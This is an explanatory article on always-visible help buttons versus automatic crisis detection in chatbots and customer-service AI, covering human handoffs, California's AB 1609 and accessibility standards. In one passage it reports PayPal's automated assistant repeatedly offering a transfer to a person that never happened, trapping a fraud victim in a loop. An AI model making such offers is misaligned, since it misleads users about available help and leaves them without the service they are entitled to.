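# Always-available help controls and model-initiated intervention in AI products

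## Two ways for help to begin

People who use products built on artificial intelligence (AI), such as chatbots and automated customer service lines, sometimes need a crisis counsellor, a human agent, a relative, or just a way to make the software stop. Help can begin in two ways. The user can operate a help control, an interface element that starts help, transfers the user to a person or stops the software. Some designers call this an escape hatch. Or the system can act first because a component called the detector has inferred that something is wrong, which is model-initiated intervention. Designers have to decide how much to rely on each, which is hard mainly because the two methods fail for different people.

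In an invented but probably ordinary case, someone opens a chatbot at eleven at night after a fight with their partner and asks how to word an apology. By one o'clock they are asking whether the relationship was ever any good, and by two they are writing, in shorter and shorter messages, about being tired of causing problems for everyone. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. For 40%, the trigger was a distressing event involving another person. At the time, 32% had no professional or peer within reach, and 33% feared being judged by the people they might have turned to. These percentages describe people who had used AI in a crisis, not everyone in distress.

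Suppose a product's only route to help is a "Get help now" button that stays in the same corner from the first message. If a user presses it, the product starts connecting them to a counsellor without having to detect that they need one. If a user who needs help doesn't press it, the chat continues as before, and the company can't distinguish them from a user who is fine.

If a product has only a detector, the software must infer when someone needs help, and a slow decline over three hours is hard to catch because no single message has to look alarming. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows, and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content. OpenAI later reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5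 Instant, then its default model, but still described risk that emerges gradually as a difficult, long-term problem. The person gets help without asking when the detector is triggered, but otherwise has no help button on the screen and has to think of a helpline unaided.

A product with both a help button and a detector covers more people, because the detector may flag a message from someone who never uses the button, and people it misses may still press the button. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because someone who is ashamed of the state they are in may well avoid the button and also word their messages so carefully that the detector misses them.

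### The parts of a help mechanism

Any such mechanism has four parts: a trigger, a confirmation step, a response, and whoever is at the other end.

The user, the chat model, or a separate classifier can trigger help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, so the chat model is the trigger. For Claude, Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations and flags those where crisis resources might help. The product's maintainers can change a classifier's threshold without retraining the chat model. A chat model that does its own detection has to judge a conversation while taking part in it.

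In customer service, a human worker watching the chat can also start the help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared chats that an algorithm escalated to a person with chats where a worker stepped in before the algorithm did. It found that human intervention was much less effective at restoring service quality once a customer's mood had soured. Workers who stepped in earlier resolved the problem and partly restored the customer's mood. Because the workers chose which chats to enter, some of the difference may reflect which customers they chose.

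Some triggers are mixed, with the user setting a rule that the system then applies. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles with AI assistance. In one condition, participants pressed a button for help. In the other, they chose an idle time in advance, such as ten seconds, and the AI moved pieces whenever they had been inactive for that long. Participants performed comparably in both conditions but viewed the AI more favourably with the timer. Only a few cents were at stake in each request, so the result may not carry over to decisions that people find frightening or embarrassing.

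The confirmation step, if there is one, comes between the trigger and the response. It may be a question to the user or a review by a staff member. It can catch mistakes when a detector triggers the help, but when the user has pressed a button, it mostly adds delay and gives them another chance to give up.

The response may be a banner, a referral, a handoff, an alert to a third person, or a stop. A referral recommends a person or service outside the conversation and leaves the user to make contact, while a handoff transfers the user directly. The person reached may be a trained counsellor, a customer service worker with a queue, or a friend who may be asleep. The table classifies four familiar designs in these terms.

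| Design | Trigger | Confirmation | Response | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Talk to a person" button | User | None, or a menu that asks for the reason | Handoff | Customer service worker |
| Automatic helpline banner | Chat model or classifier | None before the banner appears | Referral | Counsellor, if the user makes contact |
| Alert to a relative | Chat model or classifier | None, or review by staff | Message to a third person | The relative |
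| Agent's stop button | User | Usually none | The software halts | The user |

An alert to a relative may rely on advance permission, which is consent the user gave while well. In OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, for example, staff review a flagged conversation before any message goes to a person the user has chosen.

Unlike the other help controls, the stop button doesn't summon anyone. It interrupts an agent, an AI system that carries out actions such as editing files or sending messages, and leaves the person who pressed it to deal with the problem. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state". Halting alone may not be enough, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a set of files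 may leave things worse than if it had finished. Agents can also stop on their own. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than users interrupt it.

### What counts as persistent

A help control is persistent if it is always in the same place, regardless of what the system has inferred about the user. Even a user whom the detector has never flagged can see it. Wysa, a mental health chatbot, describes an always-visible SOS button alongside its background detection, so the button is persistent. An automatic helpline banner is not persistent, even if the user has to click it, because it appears only after a detector has fired. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner in Claude also does not reappear for about two hours after it has been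 shown.

Google's chatbot Gemini is harder to classify. Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe a "one-touch" interface for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line. It appears when Gemini detects a potential crisis, and the option to contact the crisis line then stays available for the rest of the conversation. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* notes that users can also dismiss the interface. It comes close to a persistent control within that conversation, but it doesn't meet the definition because users whose distress Gemini doesn't detect never see it.

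This distinction determines how many safeguards a product has. If the only help button appears after the system detects a problem, users whose problems it misses have no button to press.

### What a help control asks of the user

Researchers in education and mental health have long divided help-seeking into stages. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply Nelson-Le Gall's 1981 model, in which a learner becomes aware of a need, decides to seek help, identifies a helper, finds a way to elicit the help and reacts to the response. They add that chatbots such as ChatGPT wait for the user to begin, which makes the first stage more important. For mental health, *Autonomy versus support* describes a similar process by Rickwood, with decision points at which a person may stop.

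To get help from an on-screen control, a user has to complete five steps: notice the trouble, accept that the help is meant for people like them, find the control, operate it, and bear the consequences. The first two steps make up self-identification. If any step fails, the user doesn't get help.

In the late-night chat, it is hard to notice when a bad evening has become something more serious, because nothing marks the change. Accepting help may be harder. Just over half of the respondents in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had never tried a helpline, although all of them had been through what they considered a mental health crisis. The researchers also found that some people turned to AI because they did not want to burden another human, and a button that connects them to a human offers what they were trying to avoid.

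A help control can be hard to find when a product hides it in a menu. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that even setting up the feature, which connects users with someone they trust, could be challenging for a person in crisis.

People weigh the consequences of using a help control before they press it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, participants preferred that the AI acknowledge what they had disclosed and then offer standard crisis resources, rather than escalate to a human at once. Opinion on an immediate handoff was polarised, and the people for whom it might be appropriate were the least inclined to want it. Yet at least 70% of the at-risk participants endorsed being redirected to human support in some form. Their reluctance seems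 to be more about losing control over the contact than about the contact itself, which would make a referral easier to accept than a handoff.

Research on call alarms for older people shows that help can go unrequested even when the need for it is unmistakable. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 53 were unable to get up after at least one fall and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. Call alarms were widely available, but nobody used them in most of the falls that led to a long time on the floor. Participants and carers said that the alarms seemed irrelevant to them, that they worried about independence and that they had practical difficulties, so the chain broke at accepting, at bearing the consequences and at operating the device. Severe cognitive impairment raised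 the odds of a long time on the floor roughly eightfold, though with a wide margin of error. The impairment that increased the need for help may also have made it harder to summon. Acute distress may have a similar effect on someone who needs a chatbot's help button, although the button differs from a call alarm in many ways.

Detection shortens this chain without removing it. A banner helps the person notice the problem and saves them from having to find help, but they must still accept the offer, make the call and live with what follows. An alert to a relative requires almost no effort from the user at the time, so it also gives them the least say. Using an agent's stop button involves little shame. The difficulty is mostly in noticing the problem, because the user has to be watching closely enough to see the software go wrong.

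### Misses and false alarms

A miss occurs when no control or detector connects a person in trouble with help. A false alarm is an intervention aimed at someone who is not in trouble. Detectors produce both errors. Help controls rarely produce false alarms, apart from accidental presses, but they can produce many misses, which are hard to count because users who don't press leave no record of why.

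A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in trouble whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it leaves alone. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that one tends to fall as the other rises. If a team lowers the threshold so that vaguer messages count as signs of distress, the detector flags more people in trouble but also more people who are just having a bad day. Even a detector with high sensitivity can leave many people without help, because someone in trouble who sees a banner and closes it still counts as correctly flagged.

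Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are in trouble. This is the accuracy that a counsellor or worried relative experiences, because they meet only the people the detector flagged. It depends heavily on how common the trouble is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (cited in Ajmani and colleagues). When trouble is that rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the users who are fine can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The same detector would have a much higher positive predictive value in an app whose users mostly come to it in distress.

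The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does in response. An unneeded banner is briefly irritating, while an unneeded message to someone's mother may be much worse. Some flags on people who are fine are deliberate. Anthropic designs its detection to cover fiction with significant themes of suicide and users who want advice on helping someone else. Showing the banner to a novelist counts as a false alarm under the definition above, even though the detector worked as designed.

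All three measures need an independent way to establish who is in trouble, which *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a reference standard. For chats, a natural candidate is a clinician's reading of the transcript. But a clinician who has only the transcript would probably judge that a user who concealed their distress was not in trouble, and the detector's failure to flag that user would be counted as a correct result.

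## Building a help control that stays within reach

A help control doesn't depend on estimating who is in trouble, but it has to lead to help when someone uses it. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott describes what happened to Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her PayPal account. PayPal's automated assistant couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. She accepted four times but was never connected. She also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. She got her $125 back after two weeks, because Elliott had contacted the company for her.

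Pollick found and used the control without trouble. Either the assistant offered a transfer it couldn't make, or the transfer failed and she wasn't told in the chat. Designers can guard against both problems by offering a transfer only when one is possible and telling the customer plainly if it fails.

*AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a state bill, quotes former US President Joe Biden's term for such dead ends, "doom loops". In August 2024 the White House promised that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would begin work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing one button. According to Elliott, the bureau never proposed the rule.

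California now has a law on the subject, AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, can be read as a specification for a help control, though it leaves several of the harder design choices open.

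### Where the control sits and what it is called

AB 1609 requires a "simple" feature for requesting a human agent on every platform through which a business provides customer service. A company that serves customers both by phone and in a chat window needs one in each. The law doesn't specify where on the screen the feature must appear. The June version, which the Senate committee analysed, would have required the feature to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", but legislators later removed "clear" and "conspicuous". In the enacted text, "conspicuous" applies only to the notice that the customer is talking to a machine and to the phone number that companies with a phone service must post on their websites. A company could probably comply with a link one or two menus down, if a court accepted that as simple.

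There is good reason to keep the help control next to the box where the customer types. A button inside the welcome message will have scrolled off the screen by the tenth exchange, which may be about when the customer gives up on the bot. Wysa's SOS button avoids this problem by staying visible throughout.

The label matters too. "Help" is a poor label in customer service because it often opens a page of articles, whereas "Talk to a person" makes clear what will happen. In a product that people use in distress, someone who is exhausted and miserable may think a button marked "SOS" or "Crisis" is meant for somebody worse off. With "Talk to a person", they don't have to decide whether they are in crisis, but the label may put off people who chose a chatbot to avoid talking to a person. A team would have to test its labels with its own users.

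### Whether typed and spoken requests count

People who can't find a button often type what they want. One of Elliott's readers, Sue Le Grand, types "representative" several times and usually gets through.

Under AB 1609, a business meets its duty if customers can ask for an agent through "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". This helps customers who know to ask. It also makes compliance easy, because the "or" seems to allow a chat window with no visible control, provided the software responds to the right words. A hidden command isn't a persistent control, since customers have to guess that it exists. It works best as a second route alongside a visible button.

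The software then has to recognise the request. If the chat model decides, it may misread the message or try again to solve the problem. A separate rule that starts the transfer when it finds phrases such as "human" or "real person" is cruder but more predictable. If "agent" were on its list, "my travel agent booked the wrong date" would trigger an unwanted transfer. Asking "Do you want to talk to a person?" first would catch most such mistakes, as long as the software acts on the answer.

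"Yes" needs its own handling because it is a request for a human when it directly follows an offer of one, but not on its own. Under AB 1609, Pollick's first "Yes" would very likely have counted as a request.

### What the user must do before a human appears

Some products offer a human only after the bot fails, and California's food delivery law works the same way. Restaurant Dive reports that delivery platforms may keep using automation for complaints but must let customers promptly reach a human representative if it can't address the issue. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline, which identifies the law as AB 578, interprets it to mean that automation cannot be the only option in a live dispute over money or service.

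When customers can get human help only after the automation has failed, somebody has to decide whether it has failed. If the software decides, the customer's request is just one more input it uses to detect failure. Making people try everything the bot offers first can also make human help less effective. In the Alibaba field experiment, human intervention did much less good once a customer's mood had soured. Under AB 1609, the customer doesn't have to give a reason or show that the bot failed.

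The bot may still ask what the problem is, which can help it choose the right agent, but the time limit starts at the request. Time the customer spends in menus before the request doesn't count. Another of Elliott's readers, Gerri Hether, spends five to ten minutes on prompts to reach a person, and nine times out of ten gets voicemail. AB 1609 might not help her much, because its only limit on the prompts is the word "simple", and the 15-minute rule doesn't apply when the request or connection is by voicemail, email or web form.

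Once the customer has asked, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them to an agent within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment, within one business day, at which an agent will contact them. After the connection, it must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and total waiting to an hour. A customer could wait 15 minutes, talk briefly, and then wait another 45 minutes, spread over several holds between departments, without the business exceeding any limit.

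The business also chooses whether to connect the customer or schedule an appointment. Someone who discovers on Friday afternoon that a thief is emptying their account might not get a call until Monday. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the customer choose, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The table compares the two versions.

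| Design choice | April 2026 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the request feature | "Clear and conspicuous" | "Simple" |
| Time allowed to reach a person | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Who chooses between waiting and an appointment | The customer | The business |
| Estimate of the waiting time | Required | Not required |
| Who chooses between text, email and phone | The customer | Not specified |

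Dropping the estimate seems a mistake, because it takes little effort to provide and lets people decide whether to stay in the queue. In a survey of 594 consumers that the Senate committee quotes, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than deal with an AI assistant at once. Of that group, 12% would wait more than five minutes and 16% would wait 11 minutes or longer. If those were separate answers, only about 28% of the group would wait more than five minutes, and the statutory limit is three times as long. A company ran the survey and its head reported it in a business column, so the figures are only a rough guide.

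A company can also charge customers for human help. Elliott reports that Frontier Airlines bills up to $25 per passenger, each way, for help from an airport agent, and another $35 for booking a ticket by talking to an agent. AB 1609 doesn't mention fees. Such fees fall hardest on customers who can't manage the automated route, who are often older or disabled.

### What the human receives

A handoff can be prompt and still make the customer start again. George Schulman, who also commented on Elliott's article, objected to having to repeat his name, address and member number when the log showed that he had verified them earlier that day. He had also dealt with agents whose shifts ended before his business was finished.

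AB 1609 doesn't specify what information the business must pass to the agent. Its one-hour limit covers waiting, so time customers spend repeating their account history to each new agent wouldn't count towards it. A handoff should at least include the customer's messages, the identity checks they have passed and a list of what the bot has already tried. A model-written summary saves the agent time but may be wrong. An agent who reads "wants a refund" when the customer is reporting a theft will start with the wrong questions. The original messages make such an error easier to spot.

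In a conversation about distress, passing the transcript to a counsellor may do harm. People sometimes tell a chatbot things because no human is reading, so they have a reason not to press a help button that sends the whole conversation without asking. The product could ask whether to share the conversation and connect the user whatever they answer. Counsellors would then sometimes start without any background, which would slow them down, but users would keep control over what they disclose.

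The human also needs to be able to fix the customer's problem. AB 1609 defines an agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support, whether or not that person can reverse a charge or unlock an account. Elliott wants a right to reach someone with the authority to make a decision. One of his readers, Nancy, couldn't get a doctor's appointment corrected because the staff member kept repeating the same documented phrase, so she accepted the wrong date. A company could comply with AB 1609 by connecting a customer within 15 minutes to a staff member like that one.

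### What happens out of hours

The duties apply only during a company's regular business hours, while its chatbot may run day and night. AB 1609 defines those hours as the ones in which the business customarily maintains customer service, including ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. It isn't entirely clear whether these schedules are minimums or just examples. They cover 50 and 56 hours respectively, about a third of the 168 hours in a week.

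A persistent control stays in place outside staffed hours, but its response has to change. It can show when staff will be back, let the customer book a call, and offer any action that can't wait, such as freezing a card. Removing the button at night is worse, because customers who notice it's gone can't tell whether the company is closed or the page is broken. Leaving the button unchanged when nobody is there to answer recreates Pollick's loop.

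A help button that works only during office hours makes little sense for a chatbot that people use in distress. The person in the late-night example was at their worst at two in the morning, and many respondents in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had turned to AI when no professional or peer was available. Unless the operator has its own counsellors on duty all night, the button has to lead to an outside service that does. AB 1609 wouldn't require either arrangement, because it covers help with goods and services. Another new California law, SB 1119, does require crisis-response procedures for companion chatbots that children use, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

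### How far AB 1609 binds a company

*Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) described the bill, when it was introduced in January 2026, as guaranteeing the right to speak with a real human. The enacted version is weaker. A company satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. If it staffs its lines sensibly and a storm then cancels a thousand flights, customers may wait two hours without the company having broken the law. The law separately excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances, emergencies or IT outages. The 15 minutes are best understood as a target that a company must plan to meet.

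Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law, so a customer stuck in a loop can complain but cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each subsequent one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $5,000 is 0.001% of annual revenue. But the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If each customer left waiting counts as one, a company that leaves a thousand customers waiting could owe almost $10 million.

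Prosecutors will also have to find the violations. An early draft of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), would have required companies to maintain a process for complaints from customers who couldn't get help from an agent. Legislators removed that requirement, along with the Attorney General's power to write detailed regulations. The complaints would have left a record of failed requests, which otherwise exists only if the company chooses to log them. Any team that wants to know whether its control works should record when each request came in, when a person answered and how many customers left before anyone did.

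The law has broad exclusions, including hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, and phone and water services that comply with certain state rules. It covers only services that the customer has paid for or will pay for, and excludes "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a chance to upgrade later. It clearly doesn't cover someone on an app's free tier but probably covers a paying subscriber to the same app, though a company could argue that the exclusion applies to the whole service. Pollick's case might have depended on this point, because a personal PayPal account is free to open.

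### The argument over the law

Communications Workers of America District 9, a union that sponsored AB 1609, argued in its letter to the Assembly committee that chatbots leave people in repetitive loops of scripted responses, and that failing to reach a person can put someone's health or employment at risk. A coalition of unions told the Senate committee that customers miss hours of work over simple problems, and gave the example of a patient who can't reach a pharmacist or health care professional. The final text gives that patient limited help, because it exempts hospitals and lets companies subject to California's rule on pharmacist consultations return a call within one business hour instead.

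The union sponsoring the bill also warned in its letter that using the technology without protections risks displacing customer service workers. AB 1609 doesn't stop a company from replacing its agents, but it makes it harder to employ none. The union therefore has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make its description of the loops wrong. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos white paper in which only 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively, while 85% said they usually need a human.

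Businesses objected mainly to the bill's cost and rigidity. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the state's chamber of commerce and its allies warned of significant costs and potentially worse service. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) addressed an earlier, much stricter version with a five-minute limit. The think tank accepted that customers can find it hard to reach a human, but called the response times too rigid and said that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals. Legislators then tripled the limit and added the good-faith standard and the appointment option, which answer much of the complaint about rigidity.

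Internet Works, an association of online companies, raised more specific objections, which the Senate committee's analysis quotes. It argued that free apps and paid subscriptions shouldn't face the same rules, that secure online tools are often safer than a phone call for verifying a customer's identity, and that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all users. The enacted text addresses much of this. It excludes free services, and a company that has no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one if customers can promptly reach an agent another way. The Business Software Alliance objected in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) to covering services that businesses sell to other businesses, and the final version exempts channels intended solely for business-to-business use.

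Internet Works also predicted that companies would retreat from chatbots to static help centres and forums. The duty to offer an agent no longer depends on having a chatbot, so a company that dropped its chatbot would still have to offer one. But the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to messages sent by email or web form, so a company that wants to save money has some reason to steer customers towards a form.

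The objection that seems to have held up best is that time limits push agents to work fast instead of solving the problem. The April draft had an exemption for cases where pressure to meet strict timing standards might increase fraud, unauthorised access or financial harm, but the enacted text does not. An agent with a growing queue may well skip an identity check or close a case too early, and a company that tracks only the 15-minute standard won't notice. Also measuring how many customers have to come back with the same problem would be a sensible way to offset that pressure.

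PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handoff to a human into their AI service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Handoffs therefore cost companies that use Zendesk less than before, because they no longer pay the AI fee on top of the agent's wages. But Zendesk now earns that fee only if the customer stays with the bot.

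### Rights to a human elsewhere

Most other laws in this area give people a right to have a human review a decision, which is narrower than a right to reach a human. Elliott describes several. California bars health plans from denying care solely on an algorithm's output. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request a review by a trained person who can overturn an algorithm's consequential decision against them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to human intervention in certain high-stakes automated decisions since 2018.

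None of these would obviously have helped Pollick. Nobody had made a decision on her request, so a right to appeal would have been of little use. AB 1609 gets the customer to a person but doesn't require that the person can change the result. A useful control needs to connect the customer to someone who can. According to the Senate committee's analysis, two US senators have proposed a federal bill that would make contact centres transfer customers to a US-based call centre on request.

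A right to deal with a human instead of an AI has broad public support. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that in a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted the law to guarantee them access to a human in health care, legal proceedings, education and benefits offices. Support ranged from about 73% for government to 79% for medical and mental health care and for cases in which an AI "decides against you". It held across party lines and among people who view AI most positively. Despite the headline, the settings the article lists don't include ordinary customer support, so the survey is weak evidence that people want the same guarantee for refunds and lost parcels.

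It is also a poor guide to how many people would press the button. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* reports reluctance about immediate handoffs, so people who want the right to a human in mental health care may still not use it.

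## Making the control usable by everyone

Some people want help but can't find the help button, read it or use the phone line behind it. Accessibility rules address part of this problem, but most regulate existing help without requiring companies to offer it.

### What the accessibility rules require

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, added a rule called Consistent Help (success criterion 3.2.6) to version 2.2 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Deque University's *WCAG 2.2 Updates* dates that version to October 2023. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.2.6 Consistent Help (Level A)* lists the four kinds of help the rule covers: contact details for a human, a channel for reaching one (such as a live chat or a form), a self-help page, and a fully automated contact such as a chatbot. If a site repeats any of these across a set of pages, it must appear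 in the same order relative to the other content on each page.

Order here means the order of the page's code, read from start to finish, not the position on the screen. If a help link comes after the search box and before the main text on one page, it must do so on the others. A link that moves around the screen but keeps its place in the code would still pass, though W3C accepts that this is unhelpful to users. The order may change when a user zooms in or turns their phone sideways, but not just because they go to another page.

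A site can pass the WCAG rule on help while offering no help at all, or a help link on only some pages. Because a chatbot counts as help, a company can also comply by keeping its chatbot in the same place and offering no human contact. The rule is about consistency across pages, but a chat product may keep a whole conversation on one page, so a help button that scrolls out of sight after ten messages probably still passes.

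W3C's advice on cognitive and learning disabilities goes beyond what WCAG requires. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* recommends making human help easy to find on every page and at every step, and reachable through a simple method such as a two-field form or a phone number that a person answers. The reason it gives is that long menus block the people who most need a human. W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) adds that users need controls that stay in the same place, don't require scrolling, are hard to press by accident and have a clear effect. Before pressing a help button, users should know whether it will place a call or share their conversation.

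For chatbots, W3C suggests recognising misspelled words, letting users dismiss and recall the bot easily, and giving human contact details if the bot hasn't responded satisfactorily after three attempts. The three-attempt rule works as a fallback but not as the only route to a human, because PayPal's assistant might well have counted each repeated offer to Amy Pollick as a satisfactory response.

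The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), or the European Accessibility Act, has required accessible websites and apps for services including consumer banking, e-commerce, e-books and telecommunications since 28 June 2025. Call centres and other support services must also provide information about accessibility in accessible modes of communication. This requirement covers support services only "where available", so the directive doesn't oblige a company to run a help desk.

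The directive's list of services doesn't mention chatbots. The directive probably covers a bank's support bot as part of the bank's website or app. A companion app is harder to classify, because the directive defines e-commerce as online services provided "with a view to concluding a consumer contract", which fits a paid subscription better than a free chat. Service providers with fewer than ten staff are exempt if their turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million, which could exclude some small mental health apps.

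Companies can show they comply by following the technical standard EN 301 549. The version in legal force is based on WCAG 2.1, which doesn't contain the Consistent Help rule. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that a new version based on WCAG 2.2 came out on 2 September 2026 and should take legal effect on 16 December, when the European Commission is due to cite it.

A separate draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Accessibility of support services for products and services* (2026), would fill the largest gap. It would require companies to put their contact details in one consistent location, show them without a login, and let users reach a human agent. The no-login requirement matters to anyone whose account has been stolen. The draft is out for consultation and may change. Even a finished standard is voluntary unless legislation refers to it, according to the European Disability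 Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*.

### One button, five users

Suppose a chat app has a small round button in the bottom corner, marked only with a telephone icon. Pressing it opens a list of reasons for calling, and choosing one starts a phone call to a staff member. The fixes below are based mostly on standards and on how the technology works, not on trials, so a team should test them with the people they are meant to help.

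A blind user may rely on a screen reader, software that reads an interface aloud in the order of its code. If the icon has no text name, the screen reader may announce only "button". If the button comes last in the code, the user may have to move through the whole conversation to reach it, even though it is always visible to a sighted user. This helps explain WCAG's emphasis on code order, which determines where this user finds the button. The team can name the button "Talk to a person", put it before the conversation in the code and give it a keyboard shortcut. The app also needs to announce that it is connecting the call, or the user won't know whether the press worked.

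A deaf user can easily find and press the help button but may be unable to use the phone call it starts. A detector that triggers a banner with only a phone number has the same problem. The simplest fix is to also offer text chat with a person, as Gemini's crisis interface does. The European Disability Forum's *Accessibility Requirements* interprets the European Accessibility Act as requiring services to offer means of contact other than the telephone. AB 1609 doesn't specify who chooses the channel, but other disability law may restrict a company that offers only calls.

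If the phone call can't be replaced, the CEN-CENELEC draft would require the support service either to handle real-time text, which appears as the user types it, or to have staff who can manage calls through a relay service. In a text relay, an operator reads the deaf person's typing aloud and types back the spoken reply. A relay suits a billing question better than a suicidal crisis, where the user would have to confide in the operator as well as the counsellor. Staff also need to recognise relay calls, since an operator's introduction can sound like the start of a sales call.

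Someone with a tremor may miss a small button or hit the one next to it. Long presses, swipes, and menus that close after a few seconds make the control even harder to use. The team can make the button larger, leave space around it, and let people operate it by keyboard or voice. The European Union directive requires products to offer alternatives to fine motor control and enough time for interaction.

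A larger button is also easier to press by accident. Asking "Are you sure?" to catch mistakes gives a person with a tremor a second target to hit, so it's probably better to start connecting at once and show a large "Cancel" button for several seconds. Time limits on the chat can also cause problems. The CEN-CENELEC draft would stop an automated system from closing a conversation unless the user confirms or a set response time has passed. If that time is short, slow typists will still lose their conversations.

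Someone who has limited literacy or is using a second language may recognise the telephone icon but not understand the list of reasons. Short, common words, a familiar symbol above each label and an option to hear the text all help. The directive caps the language of banking information at level B2, or upper intermediate, which is still too hard for many people. WCAG does little for someone who switches between languages, because it treats each language version of a site as a separate set of pages, so the help link could be at the top in English and at the bottom in Polish.

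A chatbot that converses well in Polish may transfer the user to a human agent who speaks only English. The app should send the user's language with the request. If nobody on duty speaks it, the app should tell the user before the transfer and offer an interpreter.

A voice-only product, such as a smart speaker or an automated phone line, has no screen for a button, so the control becomes a spoken command that users have to remember and the software has to recognise. W3C lists voice menus among the memory barriers that stop people with cognitive disabilities from using a service. A physical button is the closest equivalent to a persistent control, and on a phone the 0 key can do the same job. A product with neither can state the command at the start and repeat it after a silence, and it should let users interrupt while it is speaking.

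Under the CEN-CENELEC draft, a voice menu must tell callers, after reading out the options once, that they will go to a human agent if they don't make a choice the system recognises. This is useful because callers the software can't understand get help as a result of that failure. The draft also notes that callers can remember about four options, and six at most. It cites George Miller's 1956 paper, whose title gives the number as seven, plus or minus two, so the draft's figure is only a rule of thumb.

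### Detectors and differences in language

A detector works without the user having to see or press anything, but it depends on their words. A detector trained mainly on fluent, standard English may miss distress that people express in other ways, or flag people who are fine.

Someone in Manchester who writes "I could murder a curry" means that they are hungry. A Spanish speaker in despair may write "no puedo más", which means roughly "I can't take any more" but translates word for word as "I can't more". An autistic user may describe a crisis in flat, factual sentences without the usual emotional language, while another may ask detailed questions about death out of interest.

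Aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, can limit a person's messages to two or three words. Shrinking messages were a sign of trouble in the late-night chat, but short messages are normal for someone with aphasia. Other people write with a communication aid, a device they use to build messages from stored symbols or phrases. If its vocabulary has no words for abuse or suicide, they may be unable to describe either directly. A long pause may only mean that they are choosing the next symbol.

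These are reasons to expect unequal accuracy, but to measure it, a team would have to calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. One overall figure can hide a large gap. Suppose that 1,000 users are in trouble, of whom 900 write standard English and 100 write through a translator. If the detector flags 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one, it flags 860 people in all. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, even though it misses half of the people who use a translator. The improvement in safe responses that OpenAI reported is also an overall figure, so we can't tell from it whether every group benefited.

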